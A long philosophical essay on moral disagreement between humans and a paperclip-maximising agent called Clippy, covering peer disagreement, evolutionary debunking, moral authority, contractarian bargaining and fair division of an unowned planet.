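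Clippy disagrees with you about value as thoroughly as Clarisse does, but it agrees with you about physics, logic and history. Whether that makes it a peer depends on how we come to know moral truths. If we find them by reasoning, as mathematicians find theorems, then Clippy's brilliance is some evidence that it is at least your equal. Its brilliance is much weaker evidence if finding them takes sympathy. Vavova's reply therefore suits realists who think moral insight is a separate ability better than those who think a clever enough mind could work out what is good.

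Vavova also points out that disagreement with a peer matters because it is evidence that one of you made a mistake, perhaps through bias or carelessness. On the planet, neither you nor Clippy has been biased or careless. Clippy's dissent does not suggest that you have reasoned badly about value by your own standards, because Clippy starts from different ones. It may remind you that your standards could be wrong, but you could have worried about that before you met Clippy.

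Vavova acknowledges that this establishes little, since the lenient rule does not settle whether you should treat Clippy as an equal or an inferior. Kieran Setiya has objected that if there is no fact about how reliable you should think your opponent is, there may be no fact about how confident you should be in the disputed belief. Vavova replies that a rule about disagreement covers only one kind of evidence. If you had good reason to think that needless suffering is bad before you heard of Caligula, you still have it afterwards.

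That helps you more than it helps the observer, who had no opinion about the planet to keep. Vavova argues that if all you know about two people is that they are human and have radically different worldviews, you should be "not at all" confident that they are equally likely to be right about anything. So an observer who has set aside both value systems isn't entitled to conclude that you and Clippy each have a 50% chance of being right. Having no reason to rank either of you above the other doesn't give him a reason to rank you equally.

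He might assign equal chances anyway, on the principle that we should treat possibilities alike when we know nothing that favours one of them. But the chances then depend on how he counts the possibilities. If either you or Clippy must be right, each of you has a one-half chance of being right. If you might both be wrong, each of you has a one-third chance, and if the staple maximiser might be right as well, one quarter.

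### Two thermometers

You and Clippy look equally certain from the outside, but you don't learn what you believe about joy by observing yourself from the outside. In *Not Just a Truthometer*, Enoch (2010) argues that we cannot and should not treat ourselves as "truthometers", mere devices with a certain probability of getting things right. White (2009) similarly asks whether two people who disagree should think of their faculties as a third party would, as two thermometers. If two equally accurate thermometers disagree, nobody has a reason to trust one over the other. Enoch thinks this picture of ourselves is the main motivation for the equal weight view.

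Lee's *When Self-Trust and Peer-Trust Collide* illustrates Enoch's argument with an example about chocolate mousse. A man tastes the mousse and concludes that it is made from a chocolate called Guanaja. His friend Solomon, who knows as much about chocolate, says that it isn't. On Enoch's view, the man can now trust Solomon a little less, because Solomon thinks the mousse isn't Guanaja when in fact it is. That mistake counts only against Solomon, whereas the disagreement alone would count equally against them both. The man may be wrong about the mousse, but he can only start from how things seem to him.

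Lee objects that the man also knows that he makes mistakes and that Solomon is thinking the same about him. He can appreciate both facts from his own point of view, so he should trust himself no more than he trusts Solomon. This objection is persuasive about chocolate, because years of conversation have shown the two friends to be equally good judges, but less so about the planet, because nothing comparable has shown you and Clippy to be equally good judges of value. Enoch thinks the right response to disagreement depends on how well justified one's background beliefs are, and he does not hold that people may always stay as confident as they were. He also thinks little can be said about peer disagreement in general. Philosophers still disagree about these questions, though Justin (2025) reports in *More Hope for Conciliationism* that the view that we should become much less confident has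 had a largely negative reception.

Someone who has not tasted the mousse has only the two friends' word to go on. If she takes a spoonful, she will form her own opinion and become a party to the dispute. Christensen makes a related point about two people who assess the same evidence, which makes a claim 20% likely. One says 20% and the other says 80%. A third party who only averaged their opinions would say 50%. If she examines the evidence properly herself, she should end up below 50%, because she has the evidence to consider as well as the two opinions.

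The observer of the planet can similarly imagine a civilisation and a heap of wire, and ask himself which is better. He would then no longer be neutral between the two value systems, though he could still be impartial in the way a judge is. Clippy will ask where the observer got his moral sense.

### Where the convictions came from

Neither side acquired its values by checking them against the moral truth. Natural selection favoured those of your ancestors who cared about their children and companions. Some engineer, perhaps by accident, built Clippy to care about paperclips.

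*Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment* (Dale and Saad, 2024) explains why such a history might matter with an example inspired by the philosopher Richard Joyce. In it, you believe that baobab trees are native to Australia, and then discover that someone gave you a pill designed to make you believe it. The belief could still be true (one species of baobab is native to Australia), but you no longer have any justification for it.

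Sharon Street argued in 2006 that evolution presents realists with a dilemma. They must say whether the evolutionary pressures that shaped our values were related to the moral truth. If the pressures were unrelated to it, our values would be anywhere near the truth only by a remarkable coincidence. If they were related, the realist presumably thinks that ancestors who grasped moral truths left more descendants as a result. Street considers that bad science. Parents who looked after their children had more surviving children, and we can explain this without adding that looking after children is really good. Darwin thought that if people had evolved under the same conditions as hive-bees, unmarried women would consider it a sacred duty to kill their brothers.

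Street concludes that value depends on our attitudes, not that we know nothing about it. If she is right, there is no coincidence to explain. Robust realists face the problem of explaining the coincidence, and *Evolution and Moral Disagreement* notes that it arguably also arises for realists like T. M. Scanlon and for some naturalists.

The histories explain why you and Clippy are both certain, whichever of you is right. If the engineer had chosen staples, he would have built an agent just as certain about staples. Carlsmith says that whoever holds the true values "just got lucky".

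Enoch accepts that moral facts do not cause our moral beliefs, and that realists therefore have to explain why the two so often match. In *Taking Morality Seriously*, he assumes that survival, or something closely connected with it, is generally good. Creatures that believe this will try to survive, so natural selection favours the belief. Our beliefs then tend to match the truth because both are connected with survival, although neither causes the other. Enoch admits that this leaves a little luck unexplained, since natural selection happened to push us towards something good.

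Björnsson and Francén Olinder have no major objection to this explanation, but they think it answers too easy a question. There must be some explanation of why we have our moral beliefs, and anyone who also assumes that those beliefs are true can explain why they match the truth. Clippy can do this as well as Enoch can. It can say that paperclips are good, that an engineer built it to believe so, and that its belief therefore matches the truth. Enoch will reply that Clippy's explanation fails because paperclips aren't good. If Enoch is right, his explanation is better, but the observer can't tell whether he is right without already knowing what is good.

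Björnsson and Francén Olinder object, more seriously, that if moral facts play no part in how we form our beliefs, we would find the same judgements plausible even if they were false. Their plausibility would then be no sign that they were true. Enoch answers that we should be more confident that racist discrimination is unjust than we are in any theory of knowledge that implies we can't know it. Björnsson and Francén Olinder reply that we can keep both our moral knowledge and the theory that knowledge requires a causal connection if we give up the claim that moral facts have no effects, and with it robust realism as Enoch defends it. They add that Enoch argues for robust realism partly from moral premises, so if the view made moral knowledge impossible, those arguments could not show us that it was true.

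Luck does not always prevent knowledge. A girl born near a good school is lucky to learn that the earth goes round the sun, but she still knows it. Her teachers believed it because astronomers had made observations. On the robust realist's account, neither your values nor Clippy's came from anything like observation. A naturalist who identifies goodness with pleasure can at least say that people have felt pleasure, but Clippy can grant this and ask how they discovered that goodness consists in pleasure.

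Luck in one's values may also affect blame. The philosopher Susan Wolf imagined JoJo, the son of a sadistic dictator, who grows up adoring his father and becomes like him. JoJo tortures people on a whim and, on reflection, fully approves of his life. Wolf argued that he is not responsible for what he does, because his upbringing has left him unable to see that it is wrong. The observer might similarly excuse Clippy, and might think that you deserve no credit for being born to creatures who love their children. But he would still want to stop JoJo. Shares of the planet are not rewards for having good values, so if the observer knew that a civilisation was better, he would not have to give Clippy a larger share to make up for its bad luck.

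### Acting on the truth

Even if you are right and have good reason to believe it, you might still doubt whether you may use force against someone equally convinced that you are wrong. In *How is Moral Disagreement a Problem for Realism?* (2008), Enoch separates this practical question from the question of whether there are moral truths. He allows that it may be arrogant to tell people from another culture that they are simply mistaken, but points out that this would be a reason not to say it rather than a reason to think it false.

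In *Moral Conflict and Political Legitimacy* (1987), Thomas Nagel asked when a state may force people to live by principles they reject. A believer who wants to ban heresy will say he is acting on the truth, not merely on his belief. Nagel replied that, from the outside, the believer's appeal to the truth is only an appeal to what he believes, and that others should treat it that way unless he can justify it from a standpoint that does not depend on who he is.

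Nagel concluded that we need more to justify coercing others than to justify a belief of our own. We have to be able to present our grounds to the people we coerce, so that they have the same basis for judgment that we do. We also have to be able to explain their disagreement by something such as missing evidence or a faulty inference, without simply assuming that we are right. You and Clippy would both fail this test, because neither of you has evidence the other lacks and neither has made a faulty inference. If the test applied to taking the planet by force, neither of you could justify doing so.

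Joseph Raz answered Nagel in *Facing Diversity* (1990). He argued that people who act on a belief normally take their reason to be the fact they believe in, not their believing it. If you pull a child out of the road because a lorry is coming, your reason is that the lorry is coming, not that you believe it is. A bystander can truly say that you acted on your belief, but you could not keep believing that the lorry was coming while treating this as just your opinion. Raz also rejected Nagel's separate standard for coercion. He thought the standards that justify a belief are already impersonal, so someone who discovers that his belief fails them should give it up rather than keep it and refrain from enforcing it. In *Equality and Partiality* (1991), Nagel abandoned his argument but continued to defend toleration on moral grounds.

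Raz is right about what your reason would be, and his point resembles Enoch's about Solomon and the mousse. But the observer may have to choose a rule for both of you to follow. If he announces that whichever side is right may take the planet by force, you will both think he means you, and both of you will attack. In practice, his rule would allow anyone who was convinced enough to use force. That gives him a good reason to choose a different rule, and you can recognise this without becoming less sure that a civilisation would be better.

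### A 60 per cent chance

Suppose instead that the observer controls the planet and has to decide who gets it. He has thought about the moral question himself and gives side A a 60% chance of being right and side B 40%. Intuitively, he should hedge by dividing the planet.

Assume that only the correct side's use of the planet has value, and that this value equals the fraction of the planet that side receives. The observer finds the expected value of a division by multiplying each side's fraction by the chance that the side is right, and adding the results.

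| Division | Value if A is right (60%) | Value if B is right (40%) | Expected value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All to A | 1 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Half each | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| All to B | 0 | 1 | 0.4 |

Giving everything to A has the highest expected value, because every extra tenth of the planet that goes to A adds 0.02. If the chances were 51% and 49%, A should still get everything, and if they were exactly equal, every division would have the same expected value of 0.5. Uncertainty alone therefore never makes an even split the best choice.

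An even split guarantees half the possible value, whereas giving everything to A carries a 40% risk of getting none. A sufficiently cautious observer might prefer the guarantee, but his choice would then depend on his attitude to risk, which he would need to defend separately.

Diminishing returns can also favour a split. If the value is the square root of the share, a quarter of the planet is worth half as much as the whole. An even split has an expected value of about 0.71, against 0.6 for giving everything to A. The best division gives A about 69% of the planet and has an expected value of about 0.72.

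Returns might diminish for only one side. The planet's first city might matter more than its thousandth, because it would bring music, science and friendship to a place that had none. Clippy values every paperclip equally. If A is the civilisation and its value grows with the square root of your share, while the value of the paperclips stays proportional to Clippy's share, the observer should give you about 56% of the planet. Clippy gets the rest partly because its returns don't diminish.

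The example also assumes that giving a planet to the side that is right is worth the same whichever side that is. Suppose instead that a planet of paperclips would be worth 2 if paperclips are good at all. With proportional value, giving everything to B then has an expected value of 0.8, and the observer should back the side he thinks is probably wrong. He needs a way to compare how much is at stake on each view, which is at least as hard as finding the common scale the archangel needed for your preferences and Clippy's. Philosophers who work on moral uncertainty have not agreed on how to make this comparison.

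If he could find out who was right by waiting, he should consider leaving the planet empty for a while. If he knew for certain, he could get the full value of 1 instead of an expected 0.6. On the original assumptions, waiting would therefore be worthwhile as long as he lost less than 40% of the planet's value by doing so.

If he can't learn more and returns don't diminish, splitting the planet evenly or tossing a fair coin for all of it lowers expected value by 0.1 compared with giving it all to A. A weighted lottery that gave A a 60% chance of winning would have an expected value of only 0.52. He may think that treating both sides fairly is worth the loss. But then he is dividing the planet because of fairness, a reason he would have even if he were certain which side was right.

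## Being right and having authority over the other side

Suppose the observer becomes certain that a civilisation would be the better use of the planet. He could still deny that this entitles you to order Clippy to leave. Giving that order requires moral authority, the standing to demand that another agent act or stop, whereas telling Clippy what would be best does not.

### Command and counsel

Hobbes wrote in *Leviathan* (1651) that "Do this" can be either a command or counsel. Someone who gives counsel appeals to the hearer's own benefit, while someone who gives a command expects the hearer to act just because the speaker wants him to. Hobbes added that a man can be obliged to obey a command, for instance if he has promised to, but is never obliged to follow counsel, because he bears the harm of ignoring it.

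By this definition, a mugger who says "Hand over your wallet" gives a command, though his victim has no duty to obey. Hobbes also thought that people give commands for their own benefit, but the passer-by in the alley gains nothing by telling the men to stop beating the homeless man.

In *Law and the Second-Person Standpoint*, the philosopher Stephen Darwall (2007) imagines that someone is standing on your foot. You could get him to see that you are in pain, so that he wants the pain to stop. This gives him a reason to move, but anyone else who could relieve your pain would have the same reason, and a wince might convey it as well as words. You could instead demand that he get off. If he accepts the demand as valid, he accepts that you have the authority to make it and that you may complain if he ignores it. Darwall calls this kind of reason second-personal because it depends on one person's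 authority to claim something from another.

Darwall defines authority, valid demands and second-personal reasons in terms of one another, and he doesn't consider this circularity a flaw. He thinks it shows that nobody can derive authority or obligation from premises that leave these ideas out, such as premises about which states of the world would be desirable.

Even a strict rule does not by itself give anyone authority. Darwall describes a man who never steps on people's feet and puts this rule above everything else, but thinks he answers to nobody for keeping it and does not recognise that anyone has a right to his care. Similarly, you ought not to contradict yourself, but a stranger on a bus has no standing to demand that you be consistent.

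### Bob and the chemotherapy

Carlsmith argues that objective values would not by themselves supply moral authority. Suppose hedonistic utilitarianism is objectively true, so that everyone ought to produce as much pleasure and as little pain as possible. If you are a hedonistic utilitarian, your values are true and Clippy's are false. Suppose also that Clippy is making a practical mistake when it makes paperclips. It still doesn't follow that you may order it to stop, because people often make grave practical mistakes without giving anyone else the authority to command them. Carlsmith gives the example of Bob, who seems to be deciding against chemotherapy, though he would do much better by his own lights if he had it. His friends can tell him that he is making a terrible mistake, and they may be right, but the decision is his.

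Carlsmith allows that it might sometimes be appropriate to tell Bob to have the treatment. A bigger weakness of the example is that Bob's mistake mostly harms Bob. Perhaps people are free from other people's orders only while their mistakes mostly affect themselves, whereas Clippy's mistake would deprive the world of a civilisation.

The philosopher David Estlund debated the economist Bryan Caplan about whether economists should have more political power, since they may know best which policies work. Voters' mistakes can harm everyone by producing bad laws. Even so, in *The Expert/Boss Fallacy* (Cato Unbound, 2006), Estlund says it is a fallacy to reason that because I am right about what the law should be, I should rule. He asks, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" If knowing best gave people the right to rule, we could decide whether Catholics should govern everyone else just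 by deciding whether Catholicism was true, and Catholics with enough power would not need anyone else to agree.

In *On Bosses* (Cato Unbound, 2006), Estlund adds that expertise can justify authority if people with a wide range of views, excluding crazy or vicious ones, could accept the claim to expertise. Clippy isn't crazy, since it reasons perfectly, and "vicious" doesn't seem to fit an agent that wants wire. Unless you can exclude Clippy's view on some other ground, both your claim to know better and Clippy's fail Estlund's test.

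Joseph Raz tied authority more closely to being right. He thought that one person normally has authority over another if the second would act better on the reasons he already has by following the first person's directives than by judging for himself (McBride 2011, *Darwall Versus Raz on Practical Authority*). Drivers, for example, do better if they all obey a law about which side of the road to use. Darwall objected that a man might do better to follow a financial expert's orders about his pension even though she has no right to his obedience. He may be foolish to ignore her, but he doesn't wrong her by doing so.

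Raz agreed that the expert has no authority but denied that his theory gives her any. Once she has named the best fund, her client knows as well as she does what to do and no longer needs to treat her word as an order. On McBride's reading, Raz also requires that people under an authority be able to know that it knows better than they do. Clippy could not know this about you, because it has no neutral way to check whether you are a good judge of value. So even a theory that bases authority on helping people do better would not give you authority over Clippy just because you were right.

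### Moral truths about standing

A realist can object that Carlsmith chose a convenient moral theory. Hedonistic utilitarianism ranks outcomes and includes little about who may demand what from whom, but the moral truth may include facts about this too. Perhaps the homeless man has a right not to be beaten, the men beating him owe it to him to stop, and any bystander may demand this on his behalf. The passer-by would then have moral authority as objective as anything else in morality.

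That is a good reply, and Carlsmith grants that objective values give a realist more to appeal to. But the passer-by's authority would then come from a truth about rights rather than a ranking of outcomes. He would still have it if the men enjoyed the beating so much that it increased the total pleasure in the world.

In the planet example, the realist therefore needs to show both that a civilisation would be better and that someone may demand that Clippy make way for it. The second claim is far from obvious. Perhaps agents who reach an unowned planet together have to share it, even if some of them have bad taste. In that case, an observer who knew all the moral facts would think that your plan was better but that Clippy could rightfully demand that you stop shooting.

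You would not have to let Clippy win just because you lacked authority over it. People dam rivers and shoot man-eating tigers without having authority over either. A realist may think you are justified in using force if it would bring about a much better outcome, but he would need a further argument to show that Clippy wronged you by fighting back. A utilitarian may not care whether Clippy wronged you. He can treat orders and blame as tools to use when they do some good, and ordering Clippy off the planet would probably not do any good.

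### Can Clippy ignore your reasons?

In *The Sources of Normativity*, lectures she gave in 1992, Korsgaard tries to derive authority from what it takes to act at all. Human beings notice their own impulses and have to decide whether each one is a reason to act. We treat things as important because they are important to us, so Korsgaard argues that we must also treat ourselves as important. She concludes that anyone who acts for reasons is committed to valuing their own humanity as the source of those reasons.

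This doesn't yet give anyone authority over anyone else. Korsgaard admits that consistency requires me to grant only that your ends give you reasons, just as mine give me reasons, and that this could leave us "eternally at odds". You and Clippy could each grant that the other has reasons and still go on fighting.

To fill the gap, Korsgaard argues that reasons are public in much the same way as the meanings of words. If someone calls your name in the street, you can walk on, but you will be ignoring him, and you will probably feel you owe him an excuse. Or suppose a stranger is tormenting you, and you ask how he would like it if someone did that to him. He realises that he would resent it, which involves thinking that his objection would oblige the other person to stop. Since he is only one person among others, he has to admit that your objection obliges him too. Korsgaard thinks he cannot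 escape this by claiming to be special, because by hearing your words as words he has already acknowledged that you are someone.

Clippy can probably reject your claims on it without being inconsistent. If you ask how it would like someone melting down its paperclips, it will answer that there would be fewer paperclips. It need not resent this or think that anybody owes it anything, so it makes no claim for itself that consistency would require it to grant you too. It can also understand your demands without accepting your authority, just as an officer who intercepts an order to enemy troops understands it but has no reason to obey.

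Korsgaard expects that alien scientists would share our most general concepts, such as right and good, even if they applied them differently. Anyone who does science has asked what she ought to believe, and Korsgaard infers from this that the aliens would be rational and social, but Clippy may be a brilliant scientist without being social.

### What a demand takes for granted

Darwall agrees that nobody can derive morality from rational agency alone. He imagines a "naive practical reasoner", who treats her desires as perceptions of which outcomes are valuable and acts only to bring them about. She sees no reason to do anything just because someone has the authority to demand it. Clippy could be very like her. The Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of Darwall's 2006 book, *The Second-Person Standpoint*, points out that many Kantians will doubt that such an agent is possible. Korsgaard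 (2007) doubts it in *Autonomy and the Second Person Within*. She thinks a rational mind is under its own authority, and that a will which simply accepted the authority of outcomes would be controlled by something alien to it.

Darwall starts instead from what people take for granted when they make demands. A sergeant who orders a private to do push-ups assumes that he has the authority to do so, which he would lack if they served in opposing armies. He also assumes that the private can obey because he recognises this authority, not merely because he is afraid. To obey for that reason, the private must be able to see, from a point of view the two men share, why someone in his position should do push-ups. Darwall concludes that anyone who makes a demand is committed to treating the hearer as fundamentally an equal, who can make demands in return.

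This argument does not favour the side with better values. If you order Clippy to stop, you have to take its demands on you seriously too. Korsgaard explains that regarding someone as an equal limits what you can reasonably command them to do. It would be hard to justify commanding an equal to give up everything they want. If Clippy cannot respond to demands, you can threaten it, bargain with it or fight it, but a real command would make no sense.

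A reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews asks why an agent could not opt out of making and accepting demands. Darwall thinks such an agent would fail to appreciate reasons that the rest of us can see. The reviewer replies that an oak's inability to move does not make it deficient, and that an agent without second-personal reasons may likewise just be a different kind of agent.

*Rights and the second-person standpoint* finds a dilemma in Darwall's theory. Darwall holds that a demand gives people new reasons, and that all moral obligation works this way. But the men in the alley were surely doing wrong before the passer-by spoke. Darwall can answer that they were already breaking a standing demand of the moral community, to which they and their victim belong. But you and Clippy may not belong to any such community, and an observer cannot create one by claiming to speak for it.

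### Agency and shmagency

Korsgaard's theory is a form of constitutivism, which derives norms from what it is to be an agent. Enoch (2006), in *Agency, shmagency*, objected to all such theories. Silverstein (2015), in *The Shmagency Question*, explains that the objection relies on a comparison with chess. To play chess you must be trying to checkmate your opponent, and this aim makes some moves correct. But the aim matters to you only if you have a reason to play. If the building is about to collapse, the fact that advancing your rook is the correct move gives you no reason to stay and do so.

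Enoch thinks the same is true of agency. He imagines a sceptic who is happy to be a "shmagent", a being very like an agent but without the feature that supposedly makes agents subject to the norm. The constitutivist has to give this sceptic a reason to be an agent, and a norm that applies only to agents cannot provide one.

Korsgaard replies that we cannot avoid being agents, because choosing not to act is itself an action. But Silverstein points out that we stop being agents whenever we fall asleep. J. David Velleman and Luca Ferrero have a better reply. They argue that anyone who asks for a reason to be an agent is already engaged in practical reasoning, which only agents do, and Silverstein defends a version of this argument. *Doing Away with the “Shmagency” Objection to Constitutivism* argues that the nature of agency could give agents reasons to act even if nobody had a reason to be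 an agent.

These replies work against a sceptic who asks for reasons, but Clippy doesn't ask for any. If you tell it that it doesn't count as an agent, it will keep making paperclips anyway. An observer could still judge that Clippy was breaking a norm that applied to it, if Clippy was an agent and the constitutivist had found the right norm. Velleman's theory is unlikely to include one, because he thinks that action aims at intelligibility, and Clippy's behaviour is highly intelligible. A norm of respect between agents would be more useful, but it would apply to you as well. The observer could use it to criticise how the two of you fight, but not to conclude that cities are better than wire.

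### Norms for agents with different ends

Carlsmith tentatively suggests that moral authority comes partly from cooperation. A very wide range of sophisticated and cooperative agents may have strong reason to commit to and enforce certain norms, perhaps from a standpoint where they do not know who they will turn out to be. Such norms could let agents that care about things as different as paperclips and pleasure avoid destructive conflict and pursue their own ends, as long as they respect each other's rights. On this view, a passer-by who tells the men in the alley to stop does more than impose his own wishes. He treats them, unlike tigers or avalanches, as members of a community with such norms, and holds them to its rules.

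On the planet, norms like these would probably forbid two agents from fighting a ruinous war over land they could share. Since you and Clippy both refuse to share it, the observer could tell you both to stop without deciding whether paperclips are worth anything.

Darwall would probably object that usefulness is the wrong kind of reason for an obligation. In *Morality from the second-person standpoint* (2006), he argues that neither our desires nor the value of mutual respect in our relationships can ground our obligations to other people. *Authority, Accountability, and Preemption* describes his similar objection to Raz. Even if Clippy would benefit from following a norm, it may not owe it to anyone to do so. An actual promise would avoid this difficulty. A man who promises to repay a loan only because he wants the money still owes it to the lender. But Clippy hasn't made a promise, and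 at most has a reason to make one.

### Agreement for mutual advantage

David Gauthier tried to show that even self-interested agents have reason to keep such commitments. According to Moore, in *Gauthier's Contractarian Morality*, Gauthier aimed in *Morals by Agreement* (1986) to derive moral principles from the rational choices of agents who care only about their own interests.

Suppose a war would leave you and Clippy each with 30% of what you want from the planet, and a treaty would give you each 50%. If one side broke the treaty by surprise, it would get 70% and leave the other with 10%.

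| | Clippy keeps the treaty | Clippy breaks it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **You keep the treaty** | You 50%, Clippy 50% | You 10%, Clippy 70% |
| **You break it** | You 70%, Clippy 10% | You 30%, Clippy 30% |

Each side gets more by breaking the treaty, whatever the other side does, but if both break it they are back at war. Gauthier's solution is to become a constrained maximiser, an agent disposed to keep fair terms with others who will keep them too. If agents can recognise this disposition in one another, two constrained maximisers will get 50% each, whereas a known cheat will find no partner and get 30%.

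Clippy can accept this reasoning, because the treaty brings it more paperclips. If you and Clippy actually signed a treaty, each of you could demand that the other keep it. But Eggers notes in *Applied ethics* that contractarians like Gauthier rely on a purely hypothetical agreement, so they do not have to exclude animals and small children just for being unable to consent expressly.

Carlsmith asks why an agreement that nobody made should constrain anyone. If an eccentric offered you ten million dollars to become someone who tears out a handful of hair whenever he hears a certain word, you would probably accept. But he hasn't made that offer, so you have no reason to tear out your hair when you hear the word. Gauthier replied that following terms we would have agreed to brings society as close as possible to a voluntary association. That may appeal to someone who values voluntary associations,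 but Clippy doesn't value them.

A more serious problem for Gauthier's theory is that self-interested bargainers have no reason to make concessions to anyone who can neither help nor hurt them. A hypothetical agreement can include a child who cannot speak, but she still has nothing to trade. The homeless man may have nothing his attackers want and no way to threaten them. In that case, mutual advantage would not protect him, though it would protect a machine with no feelings that controlled enough resources. Carlsmith accepts this objection to Gauthier.

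Gauthier did limit what the strong may do. Agents who want to cooperate may not first improve their position by making others worse off than those others would have been on their own, unless they must do so to avoid becoming worse off themselves. But this limit protects only those with whom the strong have reason to cooperate. If you could destroy Clippy without losing anything, and had nothing to gain from dealing with it, an observer who followed Gauthier could not object. Nor could the observer object if Clippy were in that position and destroyed you.

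Carlsmith's norms can protect the weak if agents choose them without knowing who they will be, since any agent might turn out to be weak. But the more an agent has to ignore about itself when it chooses, the harder it is to explain why the choice should bind it once it knows. A Clippy that knows it is the strongest agent in its region of space may agree that it would have chosen to protect the weak if it hadn't known this, but still see no reason to protect them now.

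Carlsmith also admits that his proposal doesn't really capture his reaction to the beating. If the men's fault is that they broke a rule that is useful to agents in general, the victim's broken rib seems to matter only indirectly. Carlsmith's reaction is simpler. He feels that the men must be stopped, as though God were roaring with anger at each kick. A subjectivist could say that we condemn the beating because we care about the victim, and that cooperative norms explain only why a stranger may give the men orders. Separating these two explanations is sensible, but it still leaves out the feeling that something beyond any human being is condemning the men.

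This omission matters less on the planet, where there is no victim. A norm that you and Clippy both had reason to accept might give the observer enough authority to end the fight. He would still have to work out how much of the planet each of you could claim under that norm.

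## Who gets what: ownership, bargaining and fair division

How much of the planet each side can claim may depend on whether anyone owned it before the conflict began. Carlsmith's *Being nicer than Clippy* distinguishes three kinds of conflict between agents with different values: defending what is yours, competing for something nobody owns, and seizing what belongs to someone else because you prefer your own use for it.

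An observer can judge who is defending property and who is seizing it without comparing the parties' goals. If Clippy breaks into your house to melt you down for your iron, most people would think you may destroy it, even if destroying it would normally be wrong. The observer can side with you in that case, and with Clippy if you raid its factory, while staying neutral between flourishing and paperclips. The observer can't settle a dispute over unowned land this way, because there is no owner to protect.

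### Neighbours who like paperclips

Carlsmith imagines a group of human beings who obey the law, treat other people kindly and spend most of their own resources on making paperclips. They store the boxes in their backyards and garages, or in warehouses if they are richer. They own the steel they use, so a liberal society would treat this as a hobby, like collecting stamps or listening to noise music, even if other people thought it was a waste.

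Carlsmith calls wishes about what other people do in a space that is properly their own "meddling preferences". Anyone who ranks whole worlds as better or worse will tend to have such wishes, because someone else's backyard full of paperclips is part of the world. But people can have these wishes without acting on them. Carlsmith discusses someone who wakes up in a civilisation of peaceful paperclip-makers, where nobody suffers and hardly anybody is happy. He thinks this person should probably leave the paperclip-makers mostly alone, even if strong enough to take over their factories.

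Suppose the paperclip-loving humans work harder and coordinate better than everyone else, never cheat anyone, and end up controlling most of the resources humanity can reach, including distant galaxies. Everyone else keeps a large, secure backyard in which to pursue joy or love, and almost everything beyond it becomes paperclips. Carlsmith thinks this would be a "catastrophic waste of potential", but he doesn't think it resembles murder or theft. The galaxies were never ours, so nobody has taken them from us, and missing out on them gives us a much weaker justification for violence than an invasion would.

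Carlsmith therefore combines a view about which outcome is better with a view about how agents may pursue it. An observer who agreed with him could hope that the civilisation wins the planet, and even help to build its ships, but would object if it won by killing a rival that followed the rules. This position is coherent, but it gets harder to hold as the stakes rise, because a small theft might seem worth committing if it prevented catastrophic waste.

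Carlsmith's main reason for keeping to the rules anyway is what he calls niceness, which includes giving other agents' preferences some weight for their own sake, though he doesn't go as far as preference utilitarianism. He also thinks respecting boundaries has practical benefits, since it saves resources that the parties would otherwise use to fight. Those benefits are clearest when the parties have roughly equal power. If you could destroy Clippy without losing anything, niceness would have to be your main reason not to.

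### Are property rules neutral?

Carlsmith admits that liberal norms are not a fully "neutral arbiter". They let people do as they like in their own backyards but don't let them torture a child there, and Carlsmith would also forbid torturing conscious software. To draw that line, an observer has to think that suffering matters, which Clippy doesn't. The observer also has to decide who can have a backyard. Carlsmith is unusually open to tolerating sophisticated agents that feel nothing, whereas an observer who cares only about welfare would see no reason to leave land to a machine that has no welfare.

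Property rules also suit some ends better than others. A stamp collector can get most of what she wants inside her own house, but a woman who most wants nobody anywhere to keep caged birds can't get that if the law lets her neighbours keep them. Clippy falls in between, because it can make paperclips on its own land but would always rather have everyone else's land too. An observer who recommends property boundaries makes a more modest claim than one who says that joy is better than paperclips, but he still favours agents who can be content with part of the world.

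### Land that nobody owns

Carlsmith compares a contest over unclaimed resources to two countries racing to settle uninhabited territory. Property rules require both countries to respect the border once there is one, but they don't determine where it should be drawn.

You and Clippy arrived together, so the popular view that land should belong to whoever arrives first doesn't favor either of you. John Locke argued in 1689 that people come to own land by working on it, provided that they leave "enough, and as good" for others. Under that condition, neither of you could take the whole planet. Without it, most of the planet would go to whoever had the faster machines.

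The observer might recommend equal shares instead, but he would need to know how many parties there are. Suppose that Clippy makes 999 copies of itself and claims 1,000 shares. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom 2020) discusses a similar problem for democracies in which software can copy itself and vote. Shulman and Bostrom expect that if people could duplicate themselves at will, we would change the rules, for example by making a person and their duplicates share one vote. The observer could likewise give one share to each value system, however many agents hold it.

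He would then have to count value systems, and humanity may have more than one. In another essay in the same series, Carlsmith asks what would stop classical utilitarians from splitting, on reflection, into groups with slightly different ideas of perfect pleasure. Each group might regard the others' ideal future as little better than paperclips. If every group got its own share, humanity's total share would grow as its values diverged. If humanity got only one share, the groups would face the same problem when dividing it among themselves.

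### One planet, four divisions

For simplicity, suppose you and Clippy are the only two parties and have agreed to negotiate. You will get a fraction x of the planet and Clippy will get the rest, 1 − x. Your utility is √x, as in the earlier example of diminishing returns, while Clippy's is proportional to 1 − x. If the talks fail, a war will ruin the planet and leave you both with a utility of 0.

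These utilities describe how each of you would choose between gambles. You would be equally happy with a quarter of the planet for certain (√0.25 = 0.5) and with a coin toss for all of it. Clippy would need at least half the planet to give up the same coin toss. Winning the whole planet would give either of you a utility of 1, but that doesn't mean it would be as good for you as for Clippy.

The simplest proposal is an equal split, with x = 1/2. It treats you and Clippy symmetrically as claimants to land. If you swapped goals, the border would stay where it was, and the observer doesn't need to know what either of you wants the land for. But this means he also ignores how much less your last acre is worth to you than your first.

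The mathematician John Nash found a way to take account of such facts without comparing one person's utility with another's. Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, assumed that a bargain between two rational people should meet these conditions:

- No other available bargain would be better for both of them.
- If their situations are symmetric, they gain equally. Nash took this to express equal bargaining skill.
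- If they lose some options that they would not have chosen anyway, the bargain stays the same.
- The bargain does not depend on the units we use for each person's utility.

Nash proved that only one rule meets all four conditions. The parties should choose the outcome that maximises the product of their gains, where each party's gain is its utility minus the utility it would have had without an agreement. On the planet, that product is √x(1 − x). Its slope is (1 − x)/(2√x) − √x, which is zero when 1 − x = 2x, so you get 1/3.

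We can apply Nash's proof to the planet. If you get a third of the land, your utility is about 0.58 and Clippy's is about 0.67. We can rescale both utilities so that each of these values becomes 1, and then no division of the planet gives the two of you a total above 2. Next, we can add imaginary options to the real ones to make a perfectly symmetric set in which the total still never exceeds 2. From that set, you should each get 1, because your positions are symmetric and no option is better for both of you. Removing the imaginary options should not change the result, because you would not have chosen them, so you should still get a third of the land.

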